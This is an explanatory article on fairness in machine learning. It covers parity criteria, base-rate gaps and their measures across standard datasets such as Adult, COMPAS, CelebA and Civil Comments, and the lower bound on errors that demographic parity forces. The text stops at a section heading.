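# Correlation between protected attributes and labels in fairness datasets, and its effect on demographic-parity corrections

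## What do base rate, demographic parity and error-rate gap mean?

Fair machine learning studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people alike, and what to do when they do not. Researchers test many of their methods on a few public datasets, including the widely used Adult dataset. It contains records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict from a person's age, education and other details whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. In the version that Zhao and Gordon (2019) used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into positive and negative) learns this pattern from the records and predicts a high income far more often for men than for women. One popular correction makes it predict a high income equally often for both sexes, so its predictions no longer match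 the difference in the records.

### Rates from a table of counts

The protected attribute, usually written A, is the characteristic across which we assess fairness, here sex. Many papers call it the "sensitive attribute". The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict. The classifier uses the features, X, to make its prediction, Ŷ. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a classifier produces the following results (the numbers are invented).

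| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High income, predicted high | 210 | 55 |
| High income, predicted low | 90 | 45 |
| Low income, predicted high | 70 | 45 |
| Low income, predicted low | 630 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of these counts.

- The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive. It is 300 in 1,000 for men, or 30%, and 10% for women, which makes a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points.
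- The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier predicts to be positive, whatever the truth: 28% of men and 10% of women. The difference, 18 points, is the parity gap.
- The true-positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts to be positive. It finds 210 of the 300 high-earning men (70%) and 55 of the 100 high-earning women (55%).
- The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly predicts to be positive: 70 of 700 low-earning men (10%) and 45 of 900 low-earning women (5%).

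An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate or the overall error. It matters which one is meant, because they can favor different groups. This classifier misses a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men, yet it makes fewer mistakes on women overall, 90 against 160, mostly because so many women in the table have low incomes and are easy to classify correctly. How to interpret a gap also depends on whether a positive prediction is good for the person, as it usually is for a job applicant but not for a borrower whom a bank's model predicts to default.

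Classifiers like this one typically come from ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation), which adjusts a model to minimise its average error on labelled examples and has no term for fairness. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal result. The classifier with the fewest errors predicts positive whenever P(Y=1 | X=x), the chance that a person with features x has a positive label, is above one half.

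Although this rule contains no instruction about groups, deleting A from the features generally doesn't stop group membership from affecting predictions, because other features correlate with A. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they predict it fairly well. Ordinary training will use them wherever they reduce the average error.

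### Three criteria

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. In the language of probability, Ŷ must be independent of A, or Ŷ ⊥ A for short:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=man) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=woman)

If demographic parity holds, knowing someone's sex doesn't help you guess the prediction they received. The parity gap measures how far a classifier is from parity. Some researchers prefer the ratio of the two selection rates, which in the table is 10/28, or about 0.36. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, traces the ratio to the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Neither measure uses the label, so a classifier that selected the 200 best-paid men and 200 women by lottery would satisfy demographic parity exactly.

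Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity that uses the label. It requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. This is written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, meaning that among people with the same label, the prediction is independent of A. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, give the example of hiring, where two applicants who are both qualified, or both unqualified, should have the same chance of the job whatever group they come from. The classifier in the table fails on both rates. Of the weaker versions that require only one rate to be equal, "equal opportunity" equalises true-positive rates and "predictive equality" equalises false-positive rates.

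Sufficiency reverses the condition, requiring that a given score imply the same chance of a positive label in every group. If R is the score, the condition is Y ⊥ A | R, so once you know a person's score, knowing their sex doesn't help you predict their label. You can also apply sufficiency to the yes-or-no prediction Ŷ by treating it as a score with two values. The predictions in the table then fail sufficiency, since 75% of the selected men have a high income (210 of 280) but only 55% of the selected women do. The underlying score might still satisfy it, because men above the cut-off can have higher scores, on average, than women above it, and the yes-or-no prediction discards that difference.

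Sufficiency is the one criterion of the three that ordinary training tends to satisfy, at least roughly, as long as the model can infer group membership from the features. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on census income data from California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness step, its scores came close to the true frequency of high incomes in each of the three largest racial groups, and among both men and women.

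Each of these has several names in the literature. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", and Barocas and colleagues call it "independence". They call equalised odds "separation". *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists "predictive parity" and "calibration within groups" alongside sufficiency, although calibration is slightly stricter because it also requires that a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of a positive label.

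If a perfect classifier replaced the one in the table, so that Ŷ = Y for everybody, its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero for both men and women, so equalised odds would hold. Sufficiency would hold too, because everyone selected would have a high income and nobody rejected would, so sex would add no information about income once the prediction was known. Both criteria would hold whatever the base rates were. But the classifier would select 300 men and 100 women. Its selection rates would equal the base rates, so its parity gap would be the base-rate gap of 20 points. A perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

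Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They argue that a predictor that reproduces the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory, so a fairness criterion should not forbid it. The argument is weaker if the labels recorded as actual outcomes are wrong more often for one group than for the other. The choice of criterion matters even more for real classifiers, which are imperfect, because when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of the three criteria, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

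### Three ways to impose demographic parity

Researchers sort the corrections by whether they act before, during or after training. All of them need data on people's protected attributes at some stage. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that privacy law, including the EU's data-protection regulation, often restricts collecting this data, and that many people decline to give it.

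Corrections of the first kind change the training data. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes their aim as reducing the correlation between the attribute and the label or the features before training. Suppose the training data has the same make-up as the table. High-earning women are then 5% of all records. If income and sex were independent, they would be 10% (half of the people are women, and a fifth of all people have high incomes), so each high-earning woman gets a weight of 2 in the training error. Similarly, each high-earning man gets a weight of 2/3, each low-earning man 8/7 and each low-earning woman 8/9. The weighted base rate is then 20% for both sexes. Resampling, which repeats some records and drops others, can have a similar effect, as can "massaging", which changes some of the training labels. These methods remove the association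 between A and Y from the training data, but the finished classifier may still select men and women at different rates, because the features can differ between men and women who have the same label.

Corrections of the second kind act during training. The simplest adds a penalty, so that the model minimises

(prediction error) + λ × (unfairness)

where the unfairness term might be the parity gap and λ, which the user chooses, sets how much it counts. With λ at zero this is ordinary training again. A close relative, which *Where to Intervene?* (2026) sets beside it, minimises the prediction error alone but admits only models whose unfairness stays below a fixed tolerance.

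A more elaborate form of penalty uses a second model, the adversary. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, built the system from several neural networks. An encoder turns a person's features into a list of numbers, the internal representation. A predictor reads the representation and predicts the label. The adversary reads the same representation and predicts the protected attribute. (They also allow for a decoder that reconstructs the original features, for cases where someone wants to reuse the representation for other tasks.) Leaving the decoder aside, the quantity in play is

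L = γ × (predictor's error on Y) − β × (adversary's error on A)

with β and γ as adjustable weights. Training alternates. One step changes the adversary so as to raise L, which means getting better at recovering A. The next changes the encoder and predictor so as to lower L, which means predicting the label well from a representation that makes A hard to recover.

If this succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution among men as among women. Anything computed from it, including the prediction, is then independent of A, so demographic parity holds. The β term alone would allow a useless solution, a representation that is the same for everybody, and the predictor's error is included to rule that out. The adversary's strength is hard to balance in practice. Edwards and Storkey report that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal to learn from, while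 a poor one gives an uninformative signal. An adversary of limited capacity can also miss remaining traces of A, so that, as Zhao and Gordon note, the method reaches demographic parity only approximately. In Zhao and Gordon's experiments on Adult, the adversary was a small network attached to the classifier's last hidden layer, the layer just before its output.

The adversary can also take the model's output as its input. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), it receives only the prediction if the goal is demographic parity. For equalised odds it also receives the true label, so the only information about A left to remove is what the prediction contains beyond the label. The inputs in the paper's toy example are the protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u, which is one unit higher on average when r is 1. Ordinary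 training gave a score that rose with 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have helped much, since u is correlated with it. Training with an adversary gave a score that rose with 0.6u − 0.6r, in which the negative weight on r exactly cancels the average difference in u between the groups.

Corrections of the third kind leave the trained model alone and change the cut-offs applied to its scores. To equalise selection in the table, one could raise the cut-off for men until only 200 pass and lower it for women until 200 do. This works on any model that outputs a score, even one that a company has bought and cannot retrain. Hardt and colleagues developed the approach for equalised odds, where fixed cut-offs are not always enough and the procedure may have to decide some cases at random. Narla, using the version in the open-source library Fairlearn, got different results from otherwise identical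 runs until setting the random seed for that step. The method also needs each person's attribute at the time of the decision. A common objection is that it openly holds men and women to different standards.

Demographic-parity corrections all aim to make the prediction independent of the protected attribute A. The label Y depends on A whenever base rates differ between groups, and the strength of that dependence varies widely across datasets. When A and Y are dependent, how much does a correction reduce accuracy, which people are affected by the added errors, and do the error-rate gaps close along with the parity gap?

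## How strongly are protected attributes and labels linked in the standard datasets?

How much a demographic-parity correction reduces accuracy depends a good deal on the data. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) imagine crime records from two communities, one where every racial group has the same crime rate and one where a particular group has a higher rate for historical reasons. Making predictions independent of race should reduce accuracy more in the second community, so they argue against holding all datasets to one fairness standard. The public datasets on which researchers test their corrections differ in the same way. The base rates of men and women are two percentage points apart in one dataset and forty points apart in another.

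### Income, rearrest and the bar exam

Researchers usually drop people with missing entries from Adult, which leaves 30,162 training records and 15,060 test records. Zhao and Gordon report that men make up 67.3% of the dataset. Just under a quarter of all the people in it have a high income.

Researchers built ACSIncome to replace Adult. It uses data from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, and the task is again to predict who earns more than a given sum. It is much larger than Adult, and users choose which states and years to include and can change the income cut-off. ACSIncome therefore has no single pair of base rates, and each paper has to report the pair for the version it uses.

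COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers use them to predict whether a person reoffends within two years. In practice, the label records whether the police arrest the person again, which isn't quite the same thing. A positive label is unfavourable to the person, unlike in Adult. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses 6,172 of these defendants and reports base rates of 0.529 for Black defendants and 0.400 for a group it calls white.

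The last of the commonly used tables of this kind comes from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which followed US law students from 1991 to 1997 and recorded who passed the bar exam. In *The Price of Diversity*, Bandi and Bertsimas (2021) kept 20,738 Black and white students with complete records for their analysis. The white students' pass rate was 30.3 percentage points higher than the Black students', while the difference between men and women was only 2.1 points. Bandi and Bertsimas add that such a gap is not by itself evidence that the exam is biased, because it does not account for differences in the students' grades and test scores.

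### Faces and comments

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with yes-or-no attributes such as Male, Blond Hair and Eyeglasses. Any attribute can serve as the label and any other as the protected attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses hair colour as the label and gender as the protected attribute, and many later papers do the same.

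With two genders and two hair colours, the images fall into four cells, a cell being one combination of protected attribute and label. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts. The 162,770 training images consist of

- 71,629 women who are not blond,
- 22,880 blond women,
- 66,874 men who are not blond, and
- 1,387 blond men.

So 24.2% of the women are blond and 2.0% of the men. It is easy to confuse these base rates with the make-up of the blond group, which is 94% female. Both figures are correct, but a base rate is always a share of the people with a given attribute. (Papers on image models often report it the other way round. *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, gives the share of bald people in CelebA who are men, which is 99.63%.)

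In CelebA's official test images, 20.2% of the women are blond, four points fewer than in the training images. The base-rate gap between women and men is therefore about 22 points in training and 18 in testing, even before anyone modifies the dataset. Only 180 test images show blond men. *ExMap* suggests that the official division into training, validation and test images was probably random, but with more than 12,000 women in the test set, a random draw of individual photographs would almost never produce a four-point difference.

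Other labels in CelebA depend on gender to different degrees. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.9% of the women in the training images are labeled Attractive, against 27.9% of the men. This label reflects the annotators' taste, and its gap of 40 points is nearly twice the gap for Blond Hair. Women also smile more often than men in these photographs, but the difference is smaller than for Blond Hair or Attractive, so Smiling is useful for testing whether a correction behaves differently under weaker dependence.

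*Through a fair looking-glass* also uses a grouping of CelebA's attributes that classes both Smiling and Blond Hair as "gender-independent". The term presumably means that annotators apply these labels in the same way to both genders. It can't mean statistical independence, because a woman in CelebA is about twelve times as likely as a man to be blond. Even a perfect classifier for blond hair would therefore have a parity gap, despite what the name suggests.

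In Civil Comments, unlike the other datasets, the protected attribute describes which identities a comment mentions. The comments come from a commenting platform for online articles that closed in 2017 and released its archive. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023), at least ten people rated each comment, and the raw label is the share of them who called it toxic. A comment counts as toxic if more than half did, and 8.0% of about two million comments do. Raters also marked the identities mentioned in some 450,000 of the comments.

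*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data, uses these 450,000 comments with eight identities. The protected attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity, regardless of who wrote it, so an insult aimed at Muslims and a Muslim's account of a family holiday both count as mentioning Muslims. *WILDS* gives the numbers of toxic and non-toxic test comments for each identity. The base rates of toxicity calculated from these counts range from 9.4% for comments that mention Christians to 31.5% for comments that mention Black people. Some majority groups also have high rates, with 28.2% for comments that mention white people and, according to Duchêne and colleagues, 22.6% for those that mention heterosexual people.

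The table collects the figures. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and label | Base rates | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | men 31.0%, women 11.3% | 19.6 | Zhao and colleagues |
| ACSIncome: income above a chosen cut-off | vary with state, year and cut-off | varies | |
| COMPAS: rearrest within two years | Black defendants 52.9%, others 40.0% | 12.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
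| LSAC: passing the bar exam, by race | higher for white than for Black students | 30.3 | Bandi and Bertsimas |
| LSAC: passing the bar exam, by gender | nearly equal | 2.1 | Bandi and Bertsimas |
| CelebA: Blond Hair | women 24.2%, men 2.0% | 22.2 | calculated from *ExMap* |
| CelebA: Attractive | women 67.9%, men 27.9% | 40.0 | *Through a fair looking-glass* |
| Civil Comments: toxic, by identity mentioned | Black 31.5%, White 28.2%, LGBTQ 27.5%, Muslim 23.3%, male 15.4%, other religions 14.9%, female 13.8%, Christian 9.4% | up to 22.1 between identities | calculated from *WILDS* |

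A comment in Civil Comments can mention more than one identity, such as women and Christians, and many comments mention none, so the gap depends on which comments are compared. The table compares two identities. Comparing comments that mention an identity with those that don't gives a different gap.

### Measuring the dependence

The base-rate gap is the simplest measure. It is zero when the label is independent of the attribute, and one only if everyone in one group has a positive label and no one in the other does. For Adult it is 0.196 (the rounded base rates give 0.197). The gap does not depend on group sizes.

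The phi coefficient does. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, each coded as 0 or 1. If p is the share of men and q is the overall base rate, then

phi = gap × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

For Adult, p is 0.673 and q is 0.246, so phi is 0.196 × √(0.220 / 0.185), or about 0.21. A phi of zero again means independence, and the sign depends only on which group and which label are coded as 1.

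Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once you know a person's group. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability q is its entropy,

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. For a random person in Adult the entropy of the label is about 0.804 bits. It is 0.893 bits for men and 0.509 for women, so the mutual information is

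0.804 − (0.673 × 0.893 + 0.327 × 0.509) ≈ 0.037 bits

Learning someone's sex removes less than a twentieth of the uncertainty about their income.

A man in Adult is 2.7 times as likely as a woman to have a high income, even though the link between sex and income looks weak when measured by correlation (phi = 0.21) or mutual information (0.037 bits). All three figures come from the same four counts. Phi and mutual information measure how well sex predicts the label for a typical person, and the typical person of either sex has a low income, so knowing their sex hardly changes the prediction. If every high earner in Adult were a man, no woman would have a positive label, but phi would still be only 0.40 because most men would have low incomes too.

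When a label is rare, its correlation (phi) with a protected attribute can be low even if the label is much more common in one group than in the other. The counts in *SwordBench* imply that about 3,699 of the 68,261 men in CelebA's training images are bald, and about 14 of the 94,509 women. Baldness is hundreds of times as common among the men, but its correlation with gender is 0.18, lower than that of income with sex in Adult. A small group has a similar effect. If women were 5% of the people in Adult and both base rates stayed the same, phi would fall to 0.09. This matters for Civil Comments, where less than 4% of the training comments mention Black people.

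The next table shows the measures for the datasets with available counts. The ratio is the higher base rate divided by the lower, and phi is an absolute value.

| Label and attribute | Gap (points) | Ratio | Phi | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: Attractive, gender | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.116 |
| CelebA: Blond Hair, gender | 22.2 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.084 |
| Adult: high income, sex | 19.6 | 2.7 | 0.21 | 0.037 |
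| COMPAS: rearrest, race | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| CelebA: Bald, gender | 5.4 | about 370 | 0.18 | 0.028 |

In CelebA, Attractive depends on gender more strongly than Blond Hair does by every measure except the ratio, by which Blond Hair depends on it far more. Demographic parity concerns differences between selection rates, so the gap is the natural measure of how much a correction has to change a classifier that reproduces the labels. The ratio, together with the cell counts, is a better guide to how one-sided the examples are. CelebA has plenty of attractive men from which a model could learn that the label isn't reserved for women, but very few blond men.

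Dividing mutual information by the entropy of the label makes it easier to compare across labels. By this measure, gender accounts for 18% of the uncertainty about baldness, while sex accounts for 5% of the uncertainty about income in Adult. This ordering agrees better with the ratios.

One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on which label is called positive. In CelebA, women are twelve times as likely as men to be blond, but men are only 1.3 times as likely as women not to be blond. Papers differ on which outcome they call positive. On COMPAS, Zhao and colleagues predict rearrest, whereas *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of reoffending as the favourable label. The gap and the mutual information are the same under either choice, and phi changes only in sign.

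### How preparation changes the dependence

Two papers can use the same dataset but have very different levels of dependence between the protected attribute and the label, most obviously because they choose different attributes. Yang and colleagues use LSAC with sex as the protected attribute. If their version resembles that of Bandi and Bertsimas, the base rates for men and women differ by about two percentage points, so a demographic-parity correction has very little to correct. With race as the protected attribute, the gap would be fourteen times as large.

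The choice of label can matter as much. On COMPAS, Bandi and Bertsimas predict whether the tool itself gave a defendant a low or a high risk score, instead of predicting rearrest. The gap between Black and white defendants is then 29 points, more than twice the gap for rearrest in the version of Zhao and colleagues. (They also leave out defendants of other races, which may account for some of the difference.)

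#### Cut-offs

Adult's label records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a different threshold would change how strongly the label is linked to sex. The incomes of 69% of the men and 89% of the women fell below $50,000, so the threshold sits at a different point in each group's distribution. A rough model of the effect of moving it assumes that the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and with means chosen to match the two base rates at $50,000. The model can then be used to estimate the link if the threshold were one standard deviation lower or higher.

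| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 69% | 42% | 28 | 1.7 |
| $50,000 | 31% | 11% | 20 | 2.7 |
| One standard deviation higher | 6.7% | 1.4% | 5 | 5.0 |

As the cut-off rises, the gap shrinks and the ratio grows, so a researcher could report that a higher cut-off makes the dataset more equal or less equal, depending on the measure. Real incomes won't follow the model exactly, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the details, because the gap must approach zero both at very low cut-offs, which nearly everyone passes, and at very high ones, which nearly everyone fails.

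The same applies to comparisons between Adult and ACSIncome. Wages and prices have risen a great deal since 1994, so $50,000 is a much less demanding cut-off in recent data. Even if the relative positions of men and women had not changed, keeping that cut-off would change the base rates and probably the gap.

Toxicity labels also depend on a cut-off, though it is less visible. Duchêne and colleagues and *WILDS* both label a comment toxic if more than half of its raters called it toxic. Requiring only one such rater might suit a site that wants to send doubtful cases to a human moderator, but it would also label many mild comments toxic. If each of ten raters independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a comment, there is a 65% chance that at least one will object and almost no chance that more than half will.

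As another invented example, suppose there are 1,000 comments that mention some identity and 1,000 that don't. If a majority of raters call 300 of the first group and 100 of the second toxic, the base rates under the majority rule are 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 3. If at least one rater calls 700 of the first group and 400 of the second toxic, the base rates under the one-rater rule are 70% and 40%, so the gap widens to 30 points while the ratio falls to 1.75. The size of this effect in the real data depends on how often raters disagree about each identity. *WILDS* raises the possibility that they disagree more about some identities than about others, in which case changing the cut-off would affect the groups unequally.

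Raters for Civil Comments could also mark a comment as severely toxic, but only 13 of the two million comments have that mark from more than half of their raters. That is too few to estimate a base rate for each of eight identities. Duchêne and colleagues dropped the label because so few comments had it.

#### Merging groups

Most fairness methods are easiest to apply to two groups, so researchers often merge groups until only two remain. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, put all COMPAS defendants who are not African-American into one group. Their version of the dataset has 6,172 defendants. Zhao and colleagues' version has the same number, divided almost identically, so the group they call white probably includes everyone who isn't African-American.

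The base rate of a merged group is the average of its parts' base rates, weighted by their sizes. Merging the other defendants with the white ones would make the gap with Black defendants look smaller if the others were rearrested more often than the white defendants, and larger if they were rearrested less often. The merged figure also hides any differences inside the group, and a classifier can satisfy demographic parity for the two groups while selecting, say, Hispanic and white defendants at quite different rates.

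For Civil Comments, *WILDS* combines five identities, including transgender and homosexual, into one LGBTQ identity because the separate groups were too small for reliable estimates of accuracy. The combined base rate of toxicity is 27.5%. In the larger collection that Duchêne and colleagues describe, 28.3% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 21.1% of those that mention transgender people. The merged rate is close to the rate for homosexual people because over four times as many comments mention them as mention transgender people.

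*WILDS* has separate attributes for Christians and Muslims, with base rates of 9.4% and 23.3%. A single attribute for any mention of religion would hide this difference, since its base rate would be roughly 14% (ignoring comments that mention more than one religion).

#### Resampling

Finally, researchers change the dependence deliberately when they choose which examples to keep. Resampling can bring the base-rate gap to zero, as the weights did in the earlier income example, or it can widen the gap. *HSFM* (2026) includes a version of CelebA whose training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 men who are not blond, and 100 images in each of the other two cells. As a result, 98% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, which raises the gap from 22 points to 96. This version is useful for testing whether a method can cope with extreme dependence, but its results are weak evidence of how the method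 would do on ordinary CelebA.

Some resampling changes the gap as a side effect. Since only 15% of CelebA's training images show blond people, a researcher may want equal numbers of blond and non-blond examples, and *HSFM* also uses a balanced version of this kind. If the researcher drops non-blond images at random until 24,267 are left, the number of blond ones, about 65% of the remaining women and 11% of the remaining men are blond. The gap grows to 54 points and phi rises from 0.31 to 0.48, even though gender played no part in choosing which images to drop. The odds ratio stays the same. The odds of being blond (blond people divided by non-blond ones) are about 15 times as high for women as for men both before and after, because dropping non-blond images at random reduces the numbers of non-blond women and non-blond men by the same factor.

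Duchêne and colleagues did something similar with Civil Comments. They kept every comment that had at least one of six kinds of toxicity and a random 10% of the rest, which left 310,000 training comments, about half of them with a toxicity label. By a rough calculation from their base rates, this sampling raises the share of toxic comments from 8% to 46% overall, and from 28% to 80% among comments that mention homosexual people. The difference between the two shares grows from about 20 points to 33.

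They did not resample the test data, so they trained their models on comments with one base-rate gap and tested them on comments with another. The mismatch is reversed in the extreme version of CelebA in *HSFM*. Its test set has 100 images in every cell, so hair colour is independent of gender and a perfect classifier would satisfy demographic parity exactly on those images.

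## Why must equal selection rates cause errors when base rates differ?

A classifier that makes no mistakes selects each group at its base rate. If the base rates differ, any classifier that selects both groups at the same rate must make some mistakes, and Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on how many. Under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap. For Adult this means

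(men's error rate) + (women's error rate) ≥ 31.0% − 11.3% = 19.7%

The two error rates must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one of them must be 9.85% or more. The same calculation gives an error rate of at least 20% for one gender when the label is Attractive in CelebA, at least about 15% for either Black or white students on the bar exam, and at least about 6.5% for one of the two groups of COMPAS defendants.

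### The proof

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake in a group. It can miss people whose label is positive, and it can wrongly select people whose label is negative. Count both as shares of the whole group. The people it selects are the positives, minus those it misses, plus those it wrongly selects, so

base rate − selection rate = (share missed) − (share wrongly selected)

A group's error rate is the share of its members who are false positives plus the share who are false negatives. The difference between these two shares equals the gap between the group's selection rate and its base rate. Neither share can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as their difference. The group's error rate is therefore at least as large as the gap between its base rate and its selection rate.

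If both groups have the same selection rate, s, the men's error rate is at least the distance between s and 31.0%, and the women's is at least the distance between s and 11.3%. For any s, these two distances add up to at least the gap between the base rates, 31.0% and 11.3%.

This argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so the limit applies to reweighting, adversarial training and group-specific cut-offs, and to classifiers that decide some cases at random.

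Many corrections reach parity only approximately, and a small change to the proof covers them. Go from the men's base rate to the men's selection rate, from there to the women's selection rate, and from there to the women's base rate. The first step is no longer than the men's error rate, the middle one is the parity gap, and the last is no longer than the women's error rate. Together they must cover the base-rate gap, so

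(men's error rate) + (women's error rate) ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

If a classifier has a parity gap of 5 points on Adult, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 14.7%. This minimum falls to zero when the parity gap is as large as the base-rate gap, as it is for a perfect classifier.

Zhao and Gordon also give a version for methods meant to hide the protected attribute in an internal representation. It replaces the parity gap with the total variation distance between the men's representations and the women's. This distance is the largest difference, over all possible sets of representations, between the share of men in the set and the share of women in it. A classifier that uses the representation labels one such set positive, so its parity gap can't exceed the distance. If the representations of men and women have the same distribution, the full limit applies to every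 classifier later built on them.

With more than two groups, the limit holds for each pair. The lowest possible sum of error rates across all groups has no simple formula, but Zhao and Gordon compute it with a linear program in the longer version of their paper. The two groups in a pair may overlap, because the proof treats each one separately. If a classifier applied to Civil Comments flags comments that mention Black people and comments that mention Christians equally often, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 22.1%, even though some comments mention both.

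### An example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women

Suppose that 310 of 1,000 men and 113 of 1,000 women have high incomes, as in the Adult dataset, and that a classifier ranks every high earner above every low earner of the same sex. It selects the top 21% of each sex. All 210 men it selects are high earners, but it misses the other 100 high-earning men. It selects all 113 high-earning women and fills the remaining 97 places with women who have low incomes.

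The error rates are 10.0% for men and 9.7% for women. Their sum, 19.7%, is the lowest possible for any classifier with demographic parity on this data. The two groups' errors are of opposite kinds. The true-positive rate, which is the share of high earners selected, is about 68% for men and 100% for women, while the false-positive rate is zero for men and about 11% for women.

Other selection rates divide the mistakes differently.

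| Common selection rate | Mistakes among 1,000 men | Mistakes among 1,000 women | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 197 missed | none | 19.7% |
| 21% | 100 missed | 97 wrongly selected | 19.7% |
| 31% | none | 197 wrongly selected | 19.7% |
| 40% | 90 wrongly selected | 287 wrongly selected | 37.7% |

When the selection rate is between the two base rates, raising it by one point removes ten misses among the men and adds ten wrong selections among the women, so the total number of errors stays the same. Above 31%, the men's base rate, the classifier wrongly selects people of both sexes, and the total grows.

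### A separate threshold for each group

Real classifiers don't rank people perfectly. They have to work with a score, which we can take to be a person's true chance of a positive label given their features and their group. If the score is η, selecting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. Selecting someone instead of rejecting them therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by

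(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

This is negative when η is above one half, which is why the classifier with the fewest errors has its cut-off there.

Now suppose the classifier must also satisfy demographic parity, with a common selection rate of 21%. If it selects one woman and rejects another with a higher score, swapping them leaves the selection rate unchanged and lowers the expected number of mistakes. The best choice is therefore to select the top-scoring 21% of women and of men, which gives each group its own score threshold.

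In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved this for pretrial detention decisions. To illustrate group-specific thresholds, they describe a rule that detains white defendants with risk scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6. Without a fairness condition, the best rule uses one threshold for everyone, which they point out is itself a form of equality.

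The remaining choice is the common selection rate. Raising it by one point brings in some men who score just at the men's threshold and some women who score just at the women's. At the best rate, the effects of these two additions on the expected number of mistakes cancel out, which requires

(share of men) × (men's threshold − ½) = (share of women) × (½ − women's threshold)

If the groups are equally large, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy this. In Adult, which has about twice as many men as women, a men's threshold of 0.6 requires a women's threshold of about 0.29. One percentage point of the men's selection rate represents about twice as many people as one point of the women's, so the men's threshold should move only about half as far from 0.5 as the women's.

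Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give a formula that also covers approximate parity:

men's threshold = ½ + t / (2 × share of men)

women's threshold = ½ − t / (2 × share of women)

Here t is the number closest to zero that reduces the parity gap to the permitted size. If the ordinary classifier already meets the condition, t is zero and both thresholds stay at one half. When many people have exactly the threshold score, the classifier may have to choose among them at random.

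The most accurate classifier under demographic parity always selects the highest-scoring people in each group. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) calls this a minimal requirement for fairness within groups. It shows that the most accurate classifier can violate this requirement under predictive parity, which requires the same share of selected people in each group to have a positive label. If nearly everyone in a small minority is well qualified and the classifier selects its best members, the majority can match their share of positive labels only if few of its own members are selected. The classifier can therefore gain accuracy by rejecting some of the minority's best candidates.

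Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study classifiers that don't know each person's group and have to estimate it from the features. The best threshold then varies from person to person, and is higher for someone whose features are typical of men and lower for someone whose features are typical of women. They measure the accuracy lost to parity by how closely the scores for the label align with the scores for the protected attribute. If the people who seem most likely to have a high income also seem most likely to be men, a correction can't remove the gender pattern without losing much of the income pattern. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that person-specific thresholds are also optimal with several protected attributes.

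### Why parity is cheap on some data

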